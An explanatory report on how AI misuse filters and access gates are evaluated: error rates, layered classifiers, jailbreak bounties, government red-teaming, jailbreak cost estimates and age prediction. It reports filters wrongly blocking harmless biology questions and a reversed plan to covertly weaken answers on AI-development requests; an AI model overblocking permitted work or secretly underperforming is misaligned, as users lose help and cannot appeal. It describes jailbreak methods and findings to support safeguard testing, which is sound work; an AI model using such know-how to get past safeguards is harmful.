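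OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a "Pareto improvement" on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses harmless ones less often. An assessor would want the rates of unsafe responses and of wrongful refusals, measured on the same requests, because a company can easily improve either one by making the other worse. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI filters whose first stage is a fast classifier that detects only the topic, such as biology, and passes everything related to it to the next stage. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of an attack.

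Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets out protocols for weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses research that uses probes, which need little compute, as a first check before a language-model classifier that needs more. So the main developers are working with broadly similar designs.

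Their published figures are still hard to compare. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). That figure can't be compared directly with a rate of 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the filter, about 5% of sessions would be affected. Companies should report the rate per request and per user, and the number of requests in a typical session.

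### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Ten million requests would include 100 dangerous ones, of which the filter would catch 95 and miss 5. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests. Of the roughly 10,095 flagged requests, only 95, or 0.9%, would be dangerous.

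The share of flags that are right is

*bd* ÷ [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of dangerous cases caught and *f* is the false reject rate. The table keeps *d* at 95% and *f* at 0.1% and changes only the base rate.

| Share of cases the safeguard should stop | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
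| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

An age gate is near the top of this table. In the earlier example, where a fifth of a site's visitors were children, face-scanning software with a threshold of 21 wrongly stopped 20% of adults. That false reject rate is 200 times the filter's, yet 55% of the people the software stopped were children.

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous requests, and it will differ between a school's homework assistant and a tool for programmers. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000 for half of its flags to be right. A company could raise the threshold to reach that rate, but the filter would then miss more attacks.

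A single flag is therefore poor evidence against a user. A company that closed an account after every flag would act on about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one. Staff could check each flag first, but at five minutes each, 10,000 flags would take about 833 hours.

Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. If a harmless user sends 100 requests, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 6,600. The errors are rarely independent, though. A toxicologist may trigger the filter several times a day with ordinary work, so reviewers need to see what the user asked as well as how often the filter flagged it.

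Low base rates also make misses almost impossible to measure on live traffic. If an age check is weak, a service that rechecks 1,000 people who passed should find some children. In the example above, the filter passes nearly 10 million requests, and only 5 are dangerous. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one dangerous request. They would have a better chance if they concentrated on requests that scored just below the threshold, but they would still miss attacks that the filter scored as completely harmless. In practice, detection rates have to be measured on attacks that testers write.

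### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Test attacks and harmless examples need labels, and someone has to define those labels. A post by Anthropic on Fable 5's cybersecurity filters divides requests into four categories: prohibited, such as creating ransomware; "high-risk dual use", such as developing a working exploit for a software flaw; "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign, such as debugging.

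Anthropic says that the difference between a legitimate and a harmful request, for high-risk dual use, is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. That information is often missing from the request. Suppose 100 people send the same words, and 99 of them are testing their own company's defences while one is planning an attack. A filter that reads only the words can only stop all 100 or none. More training data will not help, because the requests are identical. To tell these users apart, the operator needs to know more about them, and an access gate is meant to provide that information.

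Whether a classifier should block a given request can also change unpredictably, whereas a person's age changes on a known schedule. Anthropic originally wanted Fable 5 to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Under that rule, a request could become harmless because a competitor released a better model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocked searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. As a result, some requests that were correctly blocked in August would have been false rejects if blocked in September.

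The meaning of "false positive" depends on the policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the term for cases where the filter fired on content outside the policy's scope. The policy covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, so blocking a virologist's legitimate question might not count as an error. An Anthropic help page lists biology among the filters with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, although the company acknowledged in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Both can be true under this definition. Regulators should therefore ask for two figures: how often the filter departs from the policy, and how often it blocks people with a legitimate purpose.

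Labelling errors limit how low an error rate a test can measure. Suppose labellers mark 10,000 requests as harmless, but 10 are dangerous. A perfect filter would flag those 10, and the test would report a false reject rate of 0.1%. To measure rates this low, testers have to re-examine every apparent false reject, preferably with labellers who don't know what the filter decided.

Developers increasingly use language models as labellers, because people cannot read millions of conversations and privacy rules may forbid it. The cut-off developers give the model affects the result. In the test behind the 95% figure, Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answers. For the attacks by people, they required half the marks. They also found that their grader had trouble telling general knowledge from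 instructions someone could act on.

Test results also depend on how testers choose the examples. To see how Fable 5.1's filters treat searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, then had a language model grade the samples. This method finds rare cases efficiently, but it excludes requests that the probes missed. If the blocking filter relies on similar probes, the sample will tend to leave out the requests the filter is most likely to miss.

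### When several layers help

AI companies often defend an imperfect filter by pointing out that it is one of several layers. Suppose an attack has to get past two layers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

Most cases fall between these two. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to spot, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are well disguised, and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but the share that gets past both is 90% × 2% × 2% + 10% × 82% × 82%, or about 6.8%. A company that multiplied the two average rates would underestimate its risk nearly sevenfold.

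Sharma and colleagues tested successive layers of protection on a sample of the prompts people had written to attack their prototype. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% against a model trained to refuse. Adding the request classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The answer classifier therefore stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. To judge whether its errors are independent of the other layers' errors, an assessor would also need to know what share of all attacks it stops on its own. If it stopped 95% of all attacks but only 75% of those that got past the other layers, for example, that would show that the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

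If a company trains both layers on the same examples, they are likely to miss some of the same attacks. Layers that work in different ways seem more likely to fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe and separate classifiers on the same kind of data, and found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to test it, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites research in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher.

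Error rates also depend on how a company combines the layers. If either layer can block a request, false rejects add up, so two layers that each wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests could together block up to 0.2%. If the system blocks a request only when both layers flag it, false rejects fall, but an attack needs to fool only one layer. If one layer catches 99% of attacks and the other 95%, the system catches at most 95%.

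### The safety margin as a buffer

The closest equivalent of a challenge age is what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to an Anthropic developer guide, the filters were "tuned first for robustness". In its published research, the company had instead started from a limit on false rejects.

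When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. It blocked almost all biology requests at first, arguing that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the filter. In August, it rewrote the biology policy and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 4.8 by about 85% in its tests. It said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without miss rates from before and after the change, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a narrower policy.

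The margin also changes when a company responds to an attack. After Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and is not the filter's overall detection rate.

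An age buffer is measured in years, but a misuse filter's safety margin has no natural unit, so an assessor can instead measure both error rates at several thresholds. Suppose a wider margin raises the detection rate from 95% to 99% and the false reject rate from 0.1% to 5%. Across the ten million requests in the earlier example, the wider margin would catch 4 more dangerous requests and wrongly flag about 490,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 122,500 for each extra catch. That could be worthwhile if one missed request might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for a filter against minor fraud.

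Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to accept, because most users still get an answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the filters diverted about 15% of tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the difference in pass rates is only a rough measure of what users lose.

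A fallback check such as photo ID can establish that a 22-year-old is an adult, who then gets everything the site offers. Diverting a request to a weaker model does not establish whether the request was harmless, so a legitimate researcher still gets a weaker answer and an attacker still gets some help. The safety of this arrangement depends on what the weaker model can do, so an assessor should test that model as well.

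Anthropic makes this comparison for Fable 5.1. It reports that the classifiers fire consistently across its tests of hacking ability, so the guarded model performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 and gives attackers no extra help. This is good evidence about people who ask openly, but disguised requests need a separate test. Anthropic would also have to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the fallback model. By August, it was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

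Users need to know when a filter has diverted them. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, on requests about developing advanced AI models. Willison (2026) reported that the company reversed this decision within days and apologised. A hidden restriction would prevent users from appealing and outside testers from counting false rejects. It could also put users at risk if they relied on an answer without knowing it had been weakened.

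### Unequal errors by language and profession

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but the system card gives only one overall figure for each set. If each language had the same number of requests, the overall refusal rate of 0.34% for harmless requests on Claude.ai could mean 0.34% in every language, or 2.4% in one and zero in the other six. Anthropic also ran these tests without its production filters, so the results cannot show whether the classifiers treat languages equally.

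A breakdown by language would still not reveal differences between dialects. A tester could write the same harmless questions in standard British English, Nigerian English and a learner's English, then compare how often the filter flags each version. With separate samples, reliably detecting a rise in false rejects from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 requests per group, but producing test requests is much cheaper than recruiting 17-year-old volunteers.

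Regulators should judge misses differently, by the filter's detection rate in the worst language tested, because an attacker can choose the language of a request. A child taking an age check cannot choose to have a face that the software overestimates. If a filter catches 99% of attacks in English and 60% in another language, attackers who discover the difference will use the other language, with a translation tool if necessary. An average weighted by ordinary traffic would give too little weight to the languages attackers are likely to choose.

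Differences between professions are better documented. In an informal test in June 2026, seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects, so it doesn't estimate the rate in normal use. But 15 blocks out of 15 is strong evidence that the filter was then blocking most high-school biology questions, since a true rate below 80% is very unlikely. The test predates the August update, which Anthropic designed partly to allow educational questions.

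Other evidence supports this. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false rejections more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive security work than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5 does.

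A low overall rate can hide these differences. If 2% of harmless requests come from biologists, and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of those and none of the others, its overall false reject rate is 0.1%. A biologist who sends 50 harmless requests a day would have two or three of them blocked. A regulator could require companies to report false rejects separately for groups such as medical staff, chemistry teachers and security engineers, and set a maximum for each.

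Separate thresholds are easier to defend for misuse classifiers than for age checks. Treating verified virologists differently from other users does not raise the same problem as setting a different challenge age for women, because profession is not in itself a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act. Anthropic already offers more permissive safeguards to verified life scientists and security professionals. But students, independent researchers and people in countries with few recognised institutions may find it harder to prove what they do, so a company should also measure who applies for this access and whom it turns down.

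## Testing AI misuse filters against determined attackers

A filter's detection rate measures how often it catches the attacks its testers tried. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep trying other attacks until one works and then share the method.

### What an average rate hides

A jailbreak is a method of getting past an AI system's safeguards. Suppose testers write 10,000 different attacks, and a filter stops 9,990 of them, or 99.9%. Someone then posts one of the ten successful jailbreaks online, and 1,000 people paste it into the chatbot. All 1,000 get an answer, although the filter has not changed.

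Attackers can also use software to search for attacks that work. If each new attack had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of working, a program that tried 3,000 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

An attacker who gets past a misuse filter can also do far more harm than a child who gets past an age check. An age check that lets 5% of children through still protects the other 95%. But one person with working instructions for a biological weapon could harm thousands of people, and the AI company cannot take the instructions back.

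Raconteur reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, evaluated 22 models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. All 22 models were vulnerable, though only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded if each harmful behaviour came from a separate attempt.

Developers still publish average rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the newer model resists those attacks better. But the remaining 8.5% could be scattered failures, or they could all come from one method that works every time, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

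### The UK's principles for evaluating safeguards

In February 2025, the institute proposed a five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards, summarised in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy may say that users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The requirement is that safeguards must prevent them from being able to. It should also name the kinds of attacker considered and any assumptions.
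2. The developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.
3. The developer gathers evidence, such as red-teaming results and tests on existing sets of requests. Outside organisations should either produce some of this evidence or assess it.
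4. The developer plans how it will regularly reassess the safeguards after launch, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together are sufficient, and writes down why. The institute recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

Before launch, a developer following this process has to judge, among other things, its plan for reassessment. But like Ofcom's four criteria, the principles contain no pass mark, and the developer makes the final decision about its own product.

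*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a later report from the research organisation GovAI, found that there was still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommended that companies report separately on each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have weaker safeguards for some customers than for others.

### What bounty programmes have found

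Bounty programmes pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. The main prize is usually for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions.

| Programme | Participants and time | Full success | Top reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype test, reported in 2025 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours in two months | One jailbreak gets detailed answers to all ten questions | $15,000 | Nobody succeeded |
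| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, eight days, over 300,000 chats | One jailbreak passes all eight levels | $20,000 | One team succeeded; four teams won $55,000 in total |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme, April to July 2026 | Accepted applicants | One prompt answers all five biology questions without triggering moderation | $25,000, raised to $50,000 on 9 July | Findings confidential |
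| OpenAI's continuing programme, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | A universal jailbreak defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Findings confidential |

The prototype test, described in Anthropic's introduction of its classifiers, produced the most reassuring result, but that prototype refused far too many ordinary requests to be sold. If every hour of effort had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, finding none in 3,000 hours would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people who each spent an hour trying would find about ten. In the public challenge, described in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, participants found a universal jailbreak within eight days.

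A jailbreak bounty is harder to win when one prompt must answer more questions. OpenAI's 2025 bounty on GPT-5 required one prompt to answer ten questions, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required five. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question, and one try at each, would clear five questions 33% of the time and ten questions 11% of the time. A report that "nobody found a universal jailbreak" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of questions and the rules on retries.

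Willison objected that Anthropic's first programme should not have sought only a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on some of the ten questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Universal jailbreaks deserve the largest prize because people can reuse them for new purposes. But someone stuck on one step of a dangerous project may need only one answer, so programmes should also report how many questions the best partial attempt answered.

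Much of the newer evidence is secret. OpenAI (2026) requires participants in its current programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that such agreements can bar researchers indefinitely from discussing a weakness, even after the company has fixed it, and may stop them from warning other companies whose models share it. They also object that companies grade the submissions themselves by unpublished rules and have a reason to play down the results. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and could gain from a larger role for outside testers. Their objection is still sound, because an assessor can learn little from a prize that nobody has publicly won if the company decides what counts as winning and unsuccessful participants cannot describe their attempts.

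Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks is more open, because anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement and publish it later at a time coordinated with the company. However, it pays nothing, so skilled people have less reason to spend weeks on it. In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

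### What government testers have found

Government testers can get more access than bounty hunters and do not depend on prizes. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI put much more effort into GPT-5.6, using over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time (80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch in July 2026. Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's account, adds that the testers developed some within hours but had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they knew things about the system that an ordinary user would not. An outsider would probably have needed longer, but the results don't show how much.

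Anthropic's Fable 5 has a better record. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it by the end of June 2026, three weeks after its launch. The company also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Three weeks is a short time, and the model was unavailable to the public for most of it.

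### Time and cost

If testers eventually break every system, the effort they needed can still show whether one is better than another. UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. A yes-or-no result would have labelled both models vulnerable and missed the improvement.

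The time to first success can still mislead, because it leaves out what happens afterwards. Suppose an attacker needs 100 hours to find a weakness in one filter but can then use it for any request. Another filter has only narrow weaknesses, and the attacker needs 5 hours to find a new one for each request.

| Requests answered | Filter with a universal weakness | Filter with narrow weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
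| 1 | 100 hours | 5 hours |
| 20 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 100 | 100 hours | 500 hours |

The first filter takes 20 times as long to beat once, but an attacker who needs 100 answers can get them in a fifth of the time the other filter would require. The first filter does even worse once somebody publishes the universal method, because the next attacker then needs almost no time. Testers should therefore record the total time for each number of requests, and report the fastest tester's result as well as the typical one, since others can copy the fastest tester's method.

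The amount of money an attacker must spend is easier to compare across companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, using software that combined known attack methods. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

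| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one covering every field tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The gap between the weakest and strongest models is large enough to be informative even if each estimate is several times too high or too low. The absolute figures are less reliable because they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and makes little further effort. FAR.AI found that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

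### Breadth and the value of the answer

A jailbreak may get past a filter without giving the attacker anything useful. The answer may be vague or wrong, or the attacker may be able to get the same help elsewhere. GovAI's report therefore recommends that companies disclose both how easily someone can bypass a model's safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores:

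- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of task it works on;
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker can obtain it.

If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, it rates 0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors can raise the total if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone had found the flaw, a jailbreak that led a model to it would have been severe. Today, every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would rate 0.

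Anthropic designed the scale after a dispute over its own model, Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. When the company tested the reported method, it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack in the report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw Amazon's findings, concluded that they involved prompts for defensive work, not mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A rating by an independent body might have settled the question sooner, because a company's rating of its own failure is less persuasive,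 even when it is right.

### Time to detect and repair

Safeguards also differ in how long a failure lasts. Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported method by 30 June, 18 days after Fable 5 was suspended, and restored access the next day. Almost nobody could use the method during the repair because the model was suspended. Most companies would be reluctant to suspend a model for every jailbreak, so a regulator needs to know how quickly they can repair a system while people are using it.

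That period has three parts. The first runs from when someone first uses the jailbreak until the company notices, which may take some time because the filter didn't block the attack. In the second, the company develops a fix, and in the third, someone confirms that the fix works. A company that reports only the time between receiving a complaint and releasing an update leaves out the first and third parts.

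Checking whether a fix works can go wrong even when the company acts quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI broke them, but the institute couldn't check the final result because the version it received had a configuration problem. For later models, OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which can reveal whether an old weakness has returned in a new model.

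Some reports may never reach anyone who can act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the developer of Grok a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive such reports, alert every affected company and publish how long each one took to fix the problem. Publishing these times would put pressure on slow companies. The clearinghouse should also test the fixes, because otherwise a company could shorten its published time with a quick update that blocks only the exact prompt in the report.

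### From red-team effort to estimated risk

None of these measures shows whether a safeguard is good enough. A safeguard that takes forty hours to bypass might deter most people from committing fraud but not someone who has spent a year planning an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn effort into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm.

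The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays red-teamers to get answers to as many as possible, and records how long each person takes. When the developer would normally ban a red-teamer's account, it tells them but lets them continue, so that the search isn't interrupted. It then adds to their recorded time the time that a separate team needed to get round a ban. The result is a curve showing how many hours of evasion it takes to get a given number of answers.

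The next step is to estimate the expected harm per year:

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The safeguards affect only *p*(*t*). If an attacker needs *r* answers and could get *Q* a day from an unguarded model, the work takes *r* ÷ *Q* days. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after *r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time from the red-team curve.

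Suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack, and each has a 1% chance of success if they persist long enough and no chance otherwise. Each attacker needs 100 answers and can get 5 a day from an unguarded model, so collecting them takes 20 days. The safeguards add 40 days.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 200 | 1% | 0.01 |
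| Unguarded model | 20 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Guarded model | 60 | 10% | 0.10 |

The unguarded model adds 0.49 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.09, so the safeguards remove about four fifths of the extra risk. If the developer's limit is 0.1, it can release the guarded model. But this estimate depends heavily on how long people persist, which no red team can measure. If 20% of people, rather than 10%, would persist for 60 days, the guarded model would add 0.19 expected successes a year and exceed the limit.

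Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. That works for some assumptions. For example, tests with skilled red-teamers should overstate how easily a novice could find a jailbreak, provided the red-teamers really try. The imaginary developer therefore pays them for success, bars them from holding shares in the company and drops those who do much worse than the others.

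It is harder to build caution into the assumption that attackers will send a guarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one. A sensible attacker would ask the guarded model only for the harmless parts of the work and get the rest from a weaker model, so the red-team curve would overstate the delay. The number of attempts may not be fixed either, because news of an easy method could encourage people who would not otherwise have tried.

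The argument also covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as having little relevant experience and less than $30,000. FAR.AI's results imply that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000, but that doesn't show that a novice couldn't afford one.

Repair time matters because a published universal jailbreak would reduce *E*(*r*) almost to zero for everybody. The imaginary developer commits to fixing the problem within a month. In one of the paper's simulations, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a month would be too slow in the example above, where an attacker with the jailbreak could finish the work in 20 days. They leave open how to make a similar case for harms that need only a few requests or a few days,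 which could include many cyberattacks.

The estimate is therefore too uncertain to serve as a pass mark. It is more useful for finding out which assumptions the decision depends on. A regulator could ask the developer to show whether the model would still be within the limit if twice the share of people persisted, evasion took half as long and the repair came a month later.

### Fixed lists of attacks

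Laboratories that test age checks for spoofing use a fixed list of attacks, such as printed photographs and masks. AI testers are developing similar lists. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced a standard benchmark for jailbreak resistance, and FAR.AI has published a minimum standard based on attacks that at least some developers already defend against.

A fixed list of attacks suits certification because every product gets the same test and another laboratory can repeat it. It also helps identify poor safeguards, since a company has little excuse for failing to stop an attack that its competitors stop. But developers can train a filter on a published list until it passes, without making it much better at stopping other attacks. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and describes its results as a floor, not proof of security.

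A model can pass a wide-ranging automated test and still fail against people who study it. FAR.AI combined known attacks and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI's experts found one in every round of testing before the model's launch. These results do not contradict each other, because UK AISI's testers had more access and the two groups may have tested different versions.

A report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *On AI Security* argues that benchmarks cannot measure security at all. It notes that over 30 years, software security moved from testing finished products towards standards for how companies build them. Process standards are useful for repair, where a regulator can check whether anyone reads incoming reports. But a company can follow a good process and still release a weak filter. A certificate for an AI filter should therefore require both a pass on the fixed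 list and a separate search by skilled people for a stated number of hours. It should expire when the model or the filter changes.

### Whether a costly barrier is enough

Anthropic argues that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce. This aim is reasonable, since the safeguards in the worked example prevented four fifths of the extra successes even though anyone who persisted for 60 days could get past them. Monitoring adds to the attacker's risk, because a person who triggers the filter repeatedly may lose the account or come to the attention of the police. OpenAI accounted for this in its GPT-5.5 bounty by rewarding only jailbreaks that did not trigger moderation.

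The argument is strongest for people who act on impulse or have few technical skills. It is weaker for organised groups, which can divide the work and share what they learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

Deterrence also depends on which other models are available. FAR.AI points out that a person refused by one model will probably try others, much as children move to pornography sites without age checks. If a model that costs $58 to jailbreak can give the same dangerous answer, raising the cost of jailbreaking another from $14,000 to $50,000 will protect few people. A regulator with a limited testing budget should therefore start with the most weakly guarded model capable of serious harm.

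## Judging access gates for AI services

A misuse filter screens individual requests, while an access gate controls who may use a capability. A filter error may release one dangerous answer, but someone wrongly admitted through a gate can keep getting answers until somebody notices. Auditors therefore have to examine both admission decisions and what happens after admission.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

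In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses. ChatGPT's age prediction is therefore a form of age inference.

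Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that, since August, users whom the model estimates to be under 18 have automatically received a restricted version of the chatbot. This version limits graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play, among other things. The prediction can override an adult date of birth. It can also change, so an adult may lose the full version after months of using it.

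OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is not confident of a user's age or has incomplete information. This works like a buffer, but OpenAI gives no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how wide it is.

An adult wrongly classified as a minor can keep using the restricted version or appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Adults moved to the restricted version by an updated prediction can appeal at any time, but OpenAI says the availability of appeals varies for other accounts. An auditor should find out how many misclassified adults have no way to appeal.

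Once Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI stops predicting that account's age. This protects the privacy of adults who dislike the monitoring. But if Persona's software mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, or a parent verifies an account and gives it to a child, age prediction will never correct the error. OpenAI could estimate how often this happens by asking a random sample of verified users to prove their age again.

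### What is known about its errors

OpenAI does not give error rates in either document. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million minors. The 12% figure comes from reporting on a postponed plan to allow erotic content, so it may not describe the current model.

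An auditor should also ask which minors the 12% covers. If 80 of every 100 minors give their true age and go straight into the restricted version, the 12 the system misses are all among the 20 who lied. The model would then be missing 60% of the minors it is meant to find.

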